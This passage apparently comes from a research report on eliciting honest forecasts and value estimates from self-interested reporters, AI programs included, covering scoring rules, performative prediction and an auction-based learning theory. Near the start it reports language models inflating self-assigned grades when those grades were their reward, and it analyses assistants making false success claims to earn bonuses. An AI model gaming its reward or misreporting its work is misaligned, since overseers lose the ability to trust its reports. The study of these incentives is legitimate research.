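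*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested a similar arrangement, using the grade a language model gave its own work as its reward. The grades rose almost to the maximum of 1 while accuracy stayed low. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 in text summarization and about 0.20 in sentiment classification. In a comparison group, models graded themselves using the same prompt, but their reward depended on the correct answers. Their rewards still tracked accuracy, which is good evidence that rewarding the grade caused much of the inflation.

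Merely mentioning a reward may have much less effect. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The experiment measured performance, not honesty, so it does not show whether a promised bonus would make a model's claims less truthful.

Occasional checks can deter false claims if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an assistant earns a bonus of 10 for a false claim that goes undetected, and the principal detects one in five. The expected bonus from lying is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the penalty must be at least 40 to make lying unprofitable.

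Su recommends several independent checks. If two such checks each catch half of all false claims, a false claim has a 25% chance of escaping both. At most a quarter of all claims can then be false and still earn the bonus, but false claims can make up a much larger share of those that earn it. If 10% of tasks succeed and the assistant always claims success, 22.5% of its claims will be false and undetected, and these will make up 69% of the claims that earn the bonus.

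### What the principal has to know

The principal must know what approval is worth to the reporter in order to charge for it, and what approval is worth relative to accuracy in order to set the bar correctly. The published version of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* points out that a company usually has some idea of what its managers want. An overseer of an AI program has to use the program's training or behavior to estimate how much it values approval and accuracy.

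The table shows what happens if the principal wrongly thinks approval is worth 0.04. The losses are calculated assuming squared error and equally common beliefs.

| True worth of approval | Charge of 0.04, bar at 0.6 | No charge, bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | approves above 0.77, loses 19% | approves above 0.70, loses 6% |
| 0.04 | approves above 0.60, loses nothing | approves above 0.60, loses nothing |
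| 0.09 | approves above 0.38, loses 31% | approves above 0.50, loses 6% |

The charge is more sensitive to the mistake because it leaves the bar at 0.6. Reporters whose true estimate is near 0.6 can then change the decision with a small lie, which squared error barely penalizes. With the bar at 0.8, they already have to exaggerate by about 0.2, and squared error penalizes any further exaggeration heavily.

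The higher bar works only if reporters exaggerate when they benefit from it. With the bar at 0.8, an honest reporter who believes 0.7 will say so, and the principal will refuse a good action. If every reporter were honest, the principal would lose a quarter of its possible gain this way. It would lose the same amount with the bar at 0.6 and no charge if every reporter exaggerated when they benefited from it. In the belief-elicitation experiments, many people answered truthfully even when they would have gained by lying, so a principal may well face both kinds of reporter. Without a charge, no single bar is right for both, but a bar of 0.6 with an accurate charge leads to the right decision in either case.

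## What happens when the estimate itself changes the reward?

An estimate is performative if announcing it changes the quantity it estimates. For example, if a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one, even if the newspaper gains nothing from the run. A company can charge a reporter for approval because it decides whether to approve, but it has less control over how customers, voters or depositors react to a published estimate.

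Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to prove that accurate forecasts can exist despite these reactions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts this history and notes that the 1954 papers did not show how to find such forecasts. A reporter who can find an accurate forecast may still score better with a false one.

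### A forecast that attracts customers

Suppose a product launch gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected reward is its probability of success. The company publishes the reporter's estimate, p, and a higher estimate attracts more customers. With probability p, many of them order early, and the launch then succeeds 70% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of success after the announcement is

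f(p) = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

An announcement p is accurate only if p = f(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of f. Here the only fixed point is 0.4. Any continuous f has at least one fixed point, and exactly one if the true chance always changes by less than the announcement does.

If the reporter announces 0.4, the chance of success is 0.4 and the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the reporter announces 0 instead, the chance of success falls to 0.2. The squared error is then 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages 0.20. The false report scores better, but it halves the principal's expected reward.

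The expected squared error is the variance of the reward, f(p)(1 − f(p)), plus the squared gap between the announcement p and the true chance f(p). Lowering the announcement from 0.4 to 0.38 lowers the true chance from 0.4 to 0.39. The resulting gap of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the expected error, while the variance falls by 0.0021. For small lies, the added error is proportional to the square of the lie, but the fall in variance is roughly proportional to the lie, so a small enough lie in the right direction lowers the expected error.

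Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in general. As before, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the chance of success is p. The slope of the reporter's expected score is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The first term rewards moving the report toward the true probability, while the second rewards changing that probability to one where honest reports score better. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an accurate report can be best only if the announcement has no influence there or G is flat there. For squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is flat only at 0.5. The paper shows that if the response f is smooth and drawn at random, then under mild conditions there is almost surely no report strictly between 0 and 1 that is both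 accurate and best.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Let L be the most the true chance can change per unit change in the report. At the best report, either the two terms in the slope cancel, or the report is at 0 or 1 and can't go further. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the gap between the report and the truth is at most L times |G′(p)|/G″(p). For squared error, this bound is never more than L/2. In the product launch, L is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2.

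They also simulated reporters who maximize this score. With two outcomes and linear responses, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the score-maximizing report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point in Euclidean distance. These responses were not modeled on real markets or elections, so the averages show only that large errors can occur without a contrived case.

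The distance to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L, so it can be much greater than the error when L is close to 1. Suppose announcing p makes the chance of success 0.024 + 0.97p, up to a maximum of 0.8. The only accurate announcement is 0.8, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. A reporter who announces 0 lowers the chance of success to 2.4% and has an expected squared error of only 0.024. The reporter's record would look excellent because it forecast failure and nearly every launch failed, but the principal would have lost almost all of the reward it could have had.

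### Rules that keep the report close to the truth

For two outcomes, the principal can make the gap as small as it likes by choosing a G whose slope grows quickly compared with its size. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function. In a simplified form, the payment is

e^(Kp)(y − p + 1/K),

for which G′(p)/G″(p) is 1/K at every report. The gap is then at most L/K. If the principal knows that L is no more than 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the report within 0.01 of the truth.

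The table shows the reporter's best announcement for the product launch under four strictly proper rules. The last is the decision scoring rule that led the reporter to be honest about both the recommendation and its value when the estimate affected only the choice of option.

| Scoring rule | Best announcement | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.18 | 0.29 |
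| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| my − m²/2 | 1 | 0.70 |

The decision scoring rule gives the principal the highest reward but the least accurate estimate. The reporter owns shares in the launch, so it promotes the launch by overstating the chance of success. Its expected score is 0.2p, which is highest when it claims that success is certain. This may suit a principal who only wants the launch to succeed, but it won't suit one who uses the estimate to set a budget.

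The exponential rule is accurate but hard to use. With K at 50, a small misreport lowers the reporter's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A person would risk either a fortune or almost nothing, and a program trained on such a score might learn to predict well only at high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. The range of stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

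With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response with a given L. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the height of G at that point is the expected score of an honest report there. The plane that touches G at that point determines the report's score. Along a contour line of G the plane is nearly level, so an error in that direction barely lowers the expected score. The proof constructs a case where moving the report along the contour shifts the true distribution uphill, where the score is higher. This needs at least three outcomes, because forecasts of two outcomes lie on a line and there is no contour to move along.

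The unavoidable error in this proof is small, roughly 0.013 times L when L is small, so the theorem rules out near-perfect accuracy but still allows useful accuracy. The theorem is also about forecasts of the whole distribution. If the principal asks only for an expected reward, the report is a single number again, and the argument for the exponential rule works for any number of possible rewards. The principal still needs a limit on how much the stated value can change the expected reward.

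### Reporters that ignore their influence

All of these reporters work out how their announcement will change the result and take advantage of it. Suppose a reporter instead treats the current chance of success as given. It announces 0, sees 20% of launches succeed, and announces 0.2 next time. Then 30% succeed, so it announces 0.3, and 35% succeed. Each step halves the distance to 0.4, where the announcement matches the success rate and the reporter has no reason to change it.

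A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the results that followed it. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the results it produces. In the product launch example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal under squared error.

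The way a program learns determines which of these it reaches. A program that moves each prediction toward the latest result leaves out the second term of the slope, so under suitable conditions it settles at a fixed point. A program that tries many announcements and repeats those that scored well will learn to use its influence and settle at 0. Developers can bring the influence back by accident, for example by training many programs of the first kind and keeping the ones with the best total scores.

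Some researchers have proposed AI systems that only make predictions, as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. This proposal led Oesterheld and colleagues to study the question. They prefer predictors that ignore their own influence on the outcome, because these report what they believe and don't try to make the world more predictable, though they caution that a program may still pursue a different objective after training. They also show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, since a trader who barely moves the price has little influence to exploit.

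Repeated correction can fail when people react strongly to the estimate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. For a more extreme example, suppose a launch succeeds whenever the announced estimate is 0.5 or less, because the staff work harder, and fails whenever it is higher. No estimate is accurate, and a reporter that keeps correcting itself will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

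Farina and Perdomo prove that randomizing solves this problem in one sense. If the reporter picks at random from all the forecasts that any "no-regret" learner has made, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss on the observed results ends up no worse than that of the best single forecast. For the extreme launch, an even mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 is nearly stable, because half of the launches succeed and no single number would have had a noticeably smaller squared error on the same results.

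The mixture is not very informative, however. Anyone who compared the announcements with the results would see that every launch succeeded after 0.50 and failed after 0.51. Perdomo proves more generally that a reporter can always find randomized forecasts that are right on average, even within many subgroups, but that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in the results. They can even have the largest squared error of any forecasts the reporter could have made.

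### Fining false reports

A principal might investigate the reporter as well as score it, for example by demanding the documents behind a forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an event whose probability moves part of the way from its original value toward the probability p that the expert announces. If the original probability is 0.4 and it moves halfway, the resulting probability is again 0.2 + 0.5p. The expert pays a fine if an audit exposes a misreport, and larger misreports are easier to expose.

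Suppose the chance of failing the audit is (p − 0.4)² and the fine is c. Under squared error, the expert's best announcement is 0.4 − 0.05/c, which is 0.35 for a fine of 1 and 0.395 for a fine of 10. No fine makes 0.4 the best announcement, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the expected fine is proportional to the square of its size. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule fails in this way unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

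Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed fee and keeping the fine. The expert then has no reason to influence the event and does best by announcing 0.4. But the audit now provides all the incentive, and it works only if false reports are easier to expose the further they are from the truth. As Chan acknowledges, this assumes some knowledge of the original probability, and a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. It is also unclear how a fine would apply to a program.

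The rule also rewards the expert for stating the original probability, which may no longer be accurate after the announcement. Chan's other model describes an election in which supporters of a sure winner stay home. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and the expert says so, the chance falls to about 64%. Only an announcement of about 78% would be accurate, but the fixed fee and the fine would lead the expert to say 90%.

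### Forecasting each possible reaction

The company could instead ask for two estimates, one for a launch with many early orders and one for a launch with few. The estimates stay at 0.7 and 0.2 whatever the company publishes, because the announcement changes only how likely each case is. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. There may be no single correct forecast, but it can be correct to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

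Suppose the principal knows which variables can influence which others, but not how strongly. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the variable it depends on blocks every route from the forecast to the result. Early orders would not be enough if publicity also made the company's staff work harder, because the 0.7 would then change with the announcement. Boeken and colleagues admit that the blocking condition may be hard to justify in practice.

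Hudson points out that conditional forecasts can also bring back the incentive to influence which estimate the principal tests. Suppose the probability of many early orders equals the reporter's stated chance of success given many early orders. Honest answers then have an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.195. If the reporter instead states that chance as 0, nobody orders early, and the expected error falls to 0.16. Zero-sum scoring removes this incentive if the company has a second reporter with the same information.

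Another solution is to penalize only the part of the error that luck doesn't explain. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate it when the principal sees several independent results after the same forecast. If n launches succeed at an average rate of a, the penalty for announcing p is

(a − p)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

The second term estimates how much random variation adds to the first. On average, the penalty equals (f(p) − p)², so the reporter no longer gains by making the launch more predictable.

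Suppose the company announces 0.4 and then launches in two similar towns. The penalty is −0.24 if one launch succeeds (48% of the time), 0.16 if both fail (36%) and 0.36 if both succeed (16%), so the average penalty is zero. If the company announces 0 instead, the penalty is 1 if both succeed, which happens 4% of the time, and otherwise zero, for an average of 0.04. Honesty is now the company's best strategy, and the company does not need to know how customers respond. The method needs at least two results after the same announcement, so it cannot be used for a single election.

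### When several announcements would be accurate

The product launch has only one fixed point, but some situations have several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that announces the probability p of a bank run. The true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. The depositors would much prefer 0.1, but a check of the newspaper's accuracy could not show that anything was wrong with 0.9.

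Accurate reports can earn different expected scores, and the one that scores best is not necessarily the one the principal would prefer. Since G is convex, a strictly proper rule never gives its best score to a fixed point that lies between two others, so 0.6 never scores best. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score. If the newspaper can also make false announcements, it minimizes its expected error by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens about 95% of the time, for an expected squared error of 0.054. The best low announcement, about 0.03, has an expected error of 0.078, so a newspaper paid for accuracy would have a reason to cause the run.

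A penalty that excludes luck would average zero at all three fixed points, so it would remove this reason without giving the newspaper any reason to prefer 0.1. A reporter that ignores its influence would end up at 0.1 if its first announcement was below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it was above, so the outcome for the bank would depend on that first announcement.

To get the better result on purpose, the principal has to put its own preference into the score. The exponential rule does this when the reporter states an expected reward, because the rule favors the highest accurate value. If the newspaper announces the probability that the bank will avoid a run, a large enough K makes the best announcement close to 0.9, and the chance of a run stays near 10%. If it announces the probability of a run under the same formula, the best announcement is also close to 0.9, but the chance of a run is about 90%.

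## How can a learner judge hypotheses by the rewards they promise?

A learning program that has to choose between many hypotheses about what to do is like a principal with many reporters. A chess program, for example, might contain one rule that favors quick attacks and another that favors careful defense. These rules have no interests of their own, so the program needs no incentives to keep them honest. But some of them recommend bad moves, and the program can follow only one at a time, so it never sees what the other moves would have led to.

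Trying each hypothesis for a while and keeping the one with the highest average reward can fail, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Suppose that in each round a learning program, which they call an agent, picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. The list is 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. The other recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if there is none. If the agent tests the first hypothesis in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, the first earns 0.4 on average and the second 0.6, although the first never gives worse advice.

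Testing at random would remove this bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that also works for agents without a source of randomness. In their theory, each hypothesis includes a promise, which is the reward the agent should get for following that hypothesis's recommendation. The first hypothesis promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and both promises hold. The second promises only 0.6 in even rounds, so the agent can tell which recommendation is better before choosing.

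### Two requirements

In each round, the agent takes one option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. A promise is therefore an estimate conditional on taking the option, like a price in a decision market.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

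1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. For any margin above zero, the average of estimate minus reward must eventually fall below that margin and stay there.
2. **Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent when its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over all the tests, falls without limit.

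Neither requirement achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 meets the other requirement because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. Together, they require the agent's estimates to be at least as high as the promises of any hypothesis whose promises are reliable, and its rewards to be at least as high as its estimates.

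### An auction between hypotheses

An auction can meet both requirements. Each hypothesis has some virtual money, called its wealth. In each round it bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose one hypothesis has a wealth of 1.2 and always promises a reward of 0.9, but following its recommendations yields only 0.4. A rival with enough wealth always promises 0.5, and following its recommendations yields that amount.

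| Round | Wealth of the overpromiser | Its bid | Rival's bid | Reward | Its wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The rival wins the third round. It pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back, so it can keep winning as long as nobody outbids it.

A good hypothesis can also lose its money through bad luck, so the agent pays every hypothesis a small allowance. In one schedule from the paper, the hypothesis in place i on the agent's list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always afford to bid again eventually, but the amount the agent pays out per round shrinks toward zero.

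If the overpromiser is first on the list, each further win takes about 0.1 in allowance, enough to raise its wealth from 0.4 to just above the rival's bid of 0.5. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000 it receives about 6.9 in total, so it wins about 69 times. The agent keeps checking the hypothesis, but less and less often.

The auction limits overestimation because whenever a bid exceeds the reward, the difference comes out of a hypothesis's wealth, which can never fall below zero. If all hypotheses start with no wealth, the total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance. Under this schedule, the average overestimate is therefore at most about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 after a million.

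Proving coverage takes one more step. When a hypothesis outpromises the agent, its wealth must be less than its promise, and therefore below 1. Otherwise it would have bid the full promise, and the agent's estimate would be at least as high. Because the hypothesis never pays more than it promised, its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record. As the allowance grows without limit, the record must therefore have fallen without limit.

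### How the auction differs from a proper score

Squared error penalizes a promise that is 0.1 too high as much as one that is 0.1 too low, but the auction penalizes only promises that are too high. A hypothesis that delivers 0.5 and wins with a promise of 0.45 makes a profit of 0.05, and if it had no competitors, it would profit most by promising 0.

Competition pushes the promises up. If a second hypothesis recommends the same option and promises 0.49, it wins instead. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compared this to a market where enough competition makes profit margins disappear. The theory covers every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within some time limit, so for a simple option like this one, almost any reward will have a hypothesis that promises it.

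The auction also does not favor predictable options, unlike squared error under the max rule. If we divide the rewards in the running example by 10, the safe option gives 0.2, and the risky one gives 1 with probability 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 0.39 gains 0.01 per test on average. It may need several allowances to survive a run of bad luck, but no hypothesis can beat it for long by recommending the safe option, because it would have to bid above 0.39 and would lose more than 0.19 each time.

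### The link to logical induction

The theory is partly based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader that a computer can run efficiently can reliably make money by trading against them. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that one consequence is that the prices must settle down, because if a price kept moving between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

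Such a market can fail when an agent uses its prices to choose. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can choose to receive either 5 or 10. A wealthy trader bets that taking 10 would turn out badly. The bet counts only if the agent takes 10. The agent trusts the market's prices and takes 5, so the market cancels the bet and the trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round. The reporter who understated an option so that nobody would test it created the same problem.

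In an auction, no hypothesis can lower another's bid. A hypothesis that recommends taking 10 and promises the full amount will win, and the reward will match its promise, however many others recommend against taking 10. Hudson's optimistic-max rule also relied on the highest estimate for each option, but it needed reporters with the same information. The auction doesn't need shared information because hypotheses that overestimate rewards lose their money.

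Decisions are harder to test than beliefs. Oesterheld told Filan that he could check someone's predictions for years without acting on them, but if the same person advised him to exercise more, he would have to follow the advice to find out whether it was good. Similarly, a logical inductor can test a new trader with a tiny stake that hardly moves the prices, whereas an agent has to carry out the winning hypothesis's recommendation in full.

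### What the agent is sure to earn

Suppose that in every round the agent can easily identify an option that gives at least some known reward whenever the agent takes it. This guaranteed reward may change from round to round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards.

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L. The option's reward is never below L, so the hypothesis's record can never fall below zero, and the coverage requirement allows the agent to reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least L. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its rewards must also average at least L. The agent need not take this option if it has found something equally good.

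A similar result holds for deterministic rewards that are too hard to predict. Suppose one option pays 0.6 and another pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every mathematical fact, so its only advice is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. Nobody can calculate that digit, and a sensible person would take the 0.6.

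The agent can learn to do the same if it faces many such choices. The result applies to rewards with a known mean if no rule within the agent's computing limits can pick out in advance a set of rounds whose average reward differs from that mean. Distant digits of π seem to behave this way, with a mean of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will therefore earn, on average, about 0.01 more per test than it promised. The agent chooses when to test the hypothesis, but it can't pick out rounds in which the digits are mostly 0, so it can't justify rejecting the hypothesis forever. The proof uses promises slightly below the mean because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 0.5 would fluctuate, and the agent could reject it whenever the record happened to be low.

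When the agent chooses between the digit and a known amount that varies, it learns to take the digit if the amount is below 0.5 and the amount if it is above 0.5. If every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 for always taking the digit or always taking the amount.

An agent that meets both requirements must use more computing power than its hypotheses. If it used no more than they do, one of them could calculate what the agent was about to do and recommend something else. It could promise a reward of 1 whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, and a reward of 0 in all other rounds. This hypothesis would repeatedly promise more than the agent's estimate, but the agent would never test it in those rounds because it would always take a different option. Tests in the other rounds could not lower the hypothesis's record, since no reward is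 below 0. The agent would therefore violate the coverage requirement.

The agent can need very little computing power beyond what its hypotheses use, because it adds new hypotheses to the auction gradually and only has to find the highest bid among those already taking part. If every hypothesis takes time proportional to the square of the round number, the agent needs that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The published algorithm for logical induction is far slower. Oesterheld attributes this to its search for prices that are consistent with the trades they would cause.

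### Kept promises instead of regret

Researchers usually judge this kind of learner, like the no-regret forecasters in the previous section, by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always following the best hypothesis in hindsight. Calculating regret requires a value for each option the agent didn't take, and these values can be misleading if the environment can predict the agent. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure amount and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the second option therefore always gets nothing. An agent that always takes the sure amount earns the most possible, but has a regret of 0.5 per round because the calculation values the second option at 1.

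If the agent has no source of randomness, its regret averages at least 0.25 per round. It can reach this minimum by taking each option half of the time, but its average reward is then 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get by always taking the sure amount. An agent that judges hypotheses by the rewards they promise earns more. When it follows a hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises 0.5, it always receives 0.5, so it learns to take the sure amount in nearly every round.

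Agents can achieve low regret in such problems by making random choices that the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most real programs could do this, but show that randomizing can leave the agent worse off. Their example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that a person will leave a visible $1,000 behind. The person then takes either the closed box alone or both the box and the $1,000.

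In the variant, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

and its regret, the difference between this and the value of the second option, is p²/4.

| Probability of taking the first option | First option pays | Second option pays | Expected reward | Regret |
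|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent earns the most by always taking the first option, which is also the choice with the highest regret. To have no regret, it must always take the second option and earn only 0.25.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had made a related criticism of standard regret. It compares the agent's reward with what another choice would have earned if the environment had still responded to the agent's actual past choices. An agent can therefore lower its regret by acting in ways that cause the environment to make every option equally bad. They propose "policy regret", which accounts for how the environment would have responded if the agent had followed the other strategy from the beginning. No algorithm can guarantee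 low policy regret in every environment, because in some environments an agent's first move might reduce its rewards forever. But they show that a guarantee is possible if the environment responds only to a limited number of recent choices.

### How well the environment must predict

In the Newcomb variant, p is always 0 or 1 for an agent that runs the auction without randomness. The agent receives 0.75 whenever it takes the first option and 0.25 whenever it takes the second. It therefore learns to follow a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.75, because it receives the promised reward.

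This depends on the environment predicting each choice correctly, including the occasional tests. Suppose instead that its predictions use only how often the agent has recently taken the first option. If the agent has nearly always taken it, the second option will give a reward of almost 1 in the rare rounds when the agent tests it. Hypotheses that recommend the second option can then promise 0.9, meet that promise in tests, and win the auction. As the agent follows them more often, the rewards from both options fall toward 0.25.

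Garrabrant found the same problem in agents that explore at random. The agent's exploration is unpredictable, so its random choices don't affect the prediction, and the agent learns to give up the larger reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn a value for each action, as Q-learning does. They proved that if such a program settles on a policy, each action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. The program therefore can't settle on always taking the first option, because an agent with that policy would get more from the second.

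### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists, who judge an option only by what it causes, would reject the argument against regret. By the time the agent chooses, the prediction has already fixed both payoffs, and the second option never pays less than the first. On this view, the option with less regret is the better one, and the agent that takes it ends up with less because the environment rewards agents that predictably choose the worse option.

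*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends this position for realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor uses statistical patterns to guess fairly well what people will do. Neal argues that people should take both boxes in these cases. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. People who faced such a predictor couldn't tell whether they were the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the closed box. Neal concludes that causal decision theory would then recommend taking only that box.

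*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues that causal reasoning can lead people to make purchases that lose money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box someone buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buyers lose 25 cents on average. But a causal reasoner knows that at least one box must be full, so one of them must have at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the causal reasoner buys it for $1.

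An agent that runs the auction would learn to refuse, because a hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises no gain or loss is always accurate. Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that a buyer could toss a coin to become unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller might notice the coin toss and empty the boxes, and that anyone with the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

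The two sides disagree about what a promise should describe. The auction tests whether a reward follows when the agent takes an option, while causal decision theorists want to know what difference the agent's choice makes to a situation that is otherwise already fixed. A record of kept promises cannot show which of these an agent should care about.

### Slow learning and short-sighted choices

All these guarantees concern the long run, which can be very long. Under the allowance schedule above, the third hypothesis on the list needs about 50 rounds to accumulate enough to compete with a rival that bids 0.5. The fifth needs about 150,000 rounds, and the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹. A more generous schedule would shorten the wait but also let bad hypotheses win more often.

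The agent never completely stops testing bad advice. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that it will occasionally follow even a disastrous hypothesis. This matters little if the worst result is a reward of 0 in one round out of a million, but it makes the method unsuitable for decisions where a single mistake could be irreversible.

The agent also considers only the reward of the current round. If taking a blue box brings a high reward this round but lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 rounds, then according to the theory, the agent should still take it. When a task consists of short episodes, the agent can treat each episode as one decision, but longer plans are harder to auction.

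*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes how forced sales can stop a hypothesis from bidding what an action is worth. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on the second day and a reward on the third, 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The reward averages 10, so a hypothesis should be willing to bid 10 for the right to it. But if it has to sell that right to anyone who offers more than it paid, another bidder can wait for the coin toss and offer slightly more than 10 only after heads. The first hypothesis then receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, or 7.5 on average, so it can't afford to outbid a hypothesis that recommends an action worth 8. Without forced sales, however, a rich bidder could buy control over long periods cheaply and keep better hypotheses out.

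### Tests in rounds of the agent's choosing

The coverage requirement lets the agent decide which rounds count as tests. When two such agents play each other, this allows a very wide range of outcomes. Suppose two agents repeatedly play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, so agents that minimize regret learn to defect.

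Two boundedly rational inductive agents can instead cooperate in nearly every round, each estimating a reward of 0.5. They test hypotheses only in rare rounds, in which the other agent always defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 receives only 0.2 in each test, so its record falls by 0.7 each time and the agent may reject it forever, even though defecting in an ordinary round would have brought 1. The agent may even reject a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6, which is what the agent earns by cooperating in ordinary rounds, because the hypothesis receives 0 in every test.

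Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same construction works for almost any outcome in which both agents earn more than they could secure against the most hostile opponent. They call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games, although here no agent cooperates out of concern for later rounds. Another pair of agents could settle into a pattern in which the first defects alone in 60% of the rounds and both cooperate in the rest. The first would earn about 0.84 per round and the second about 0.24. The theory guarantees each agent only the 0.2 it could get by always defecting.

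## How accurate are language models' estimates of their own success?

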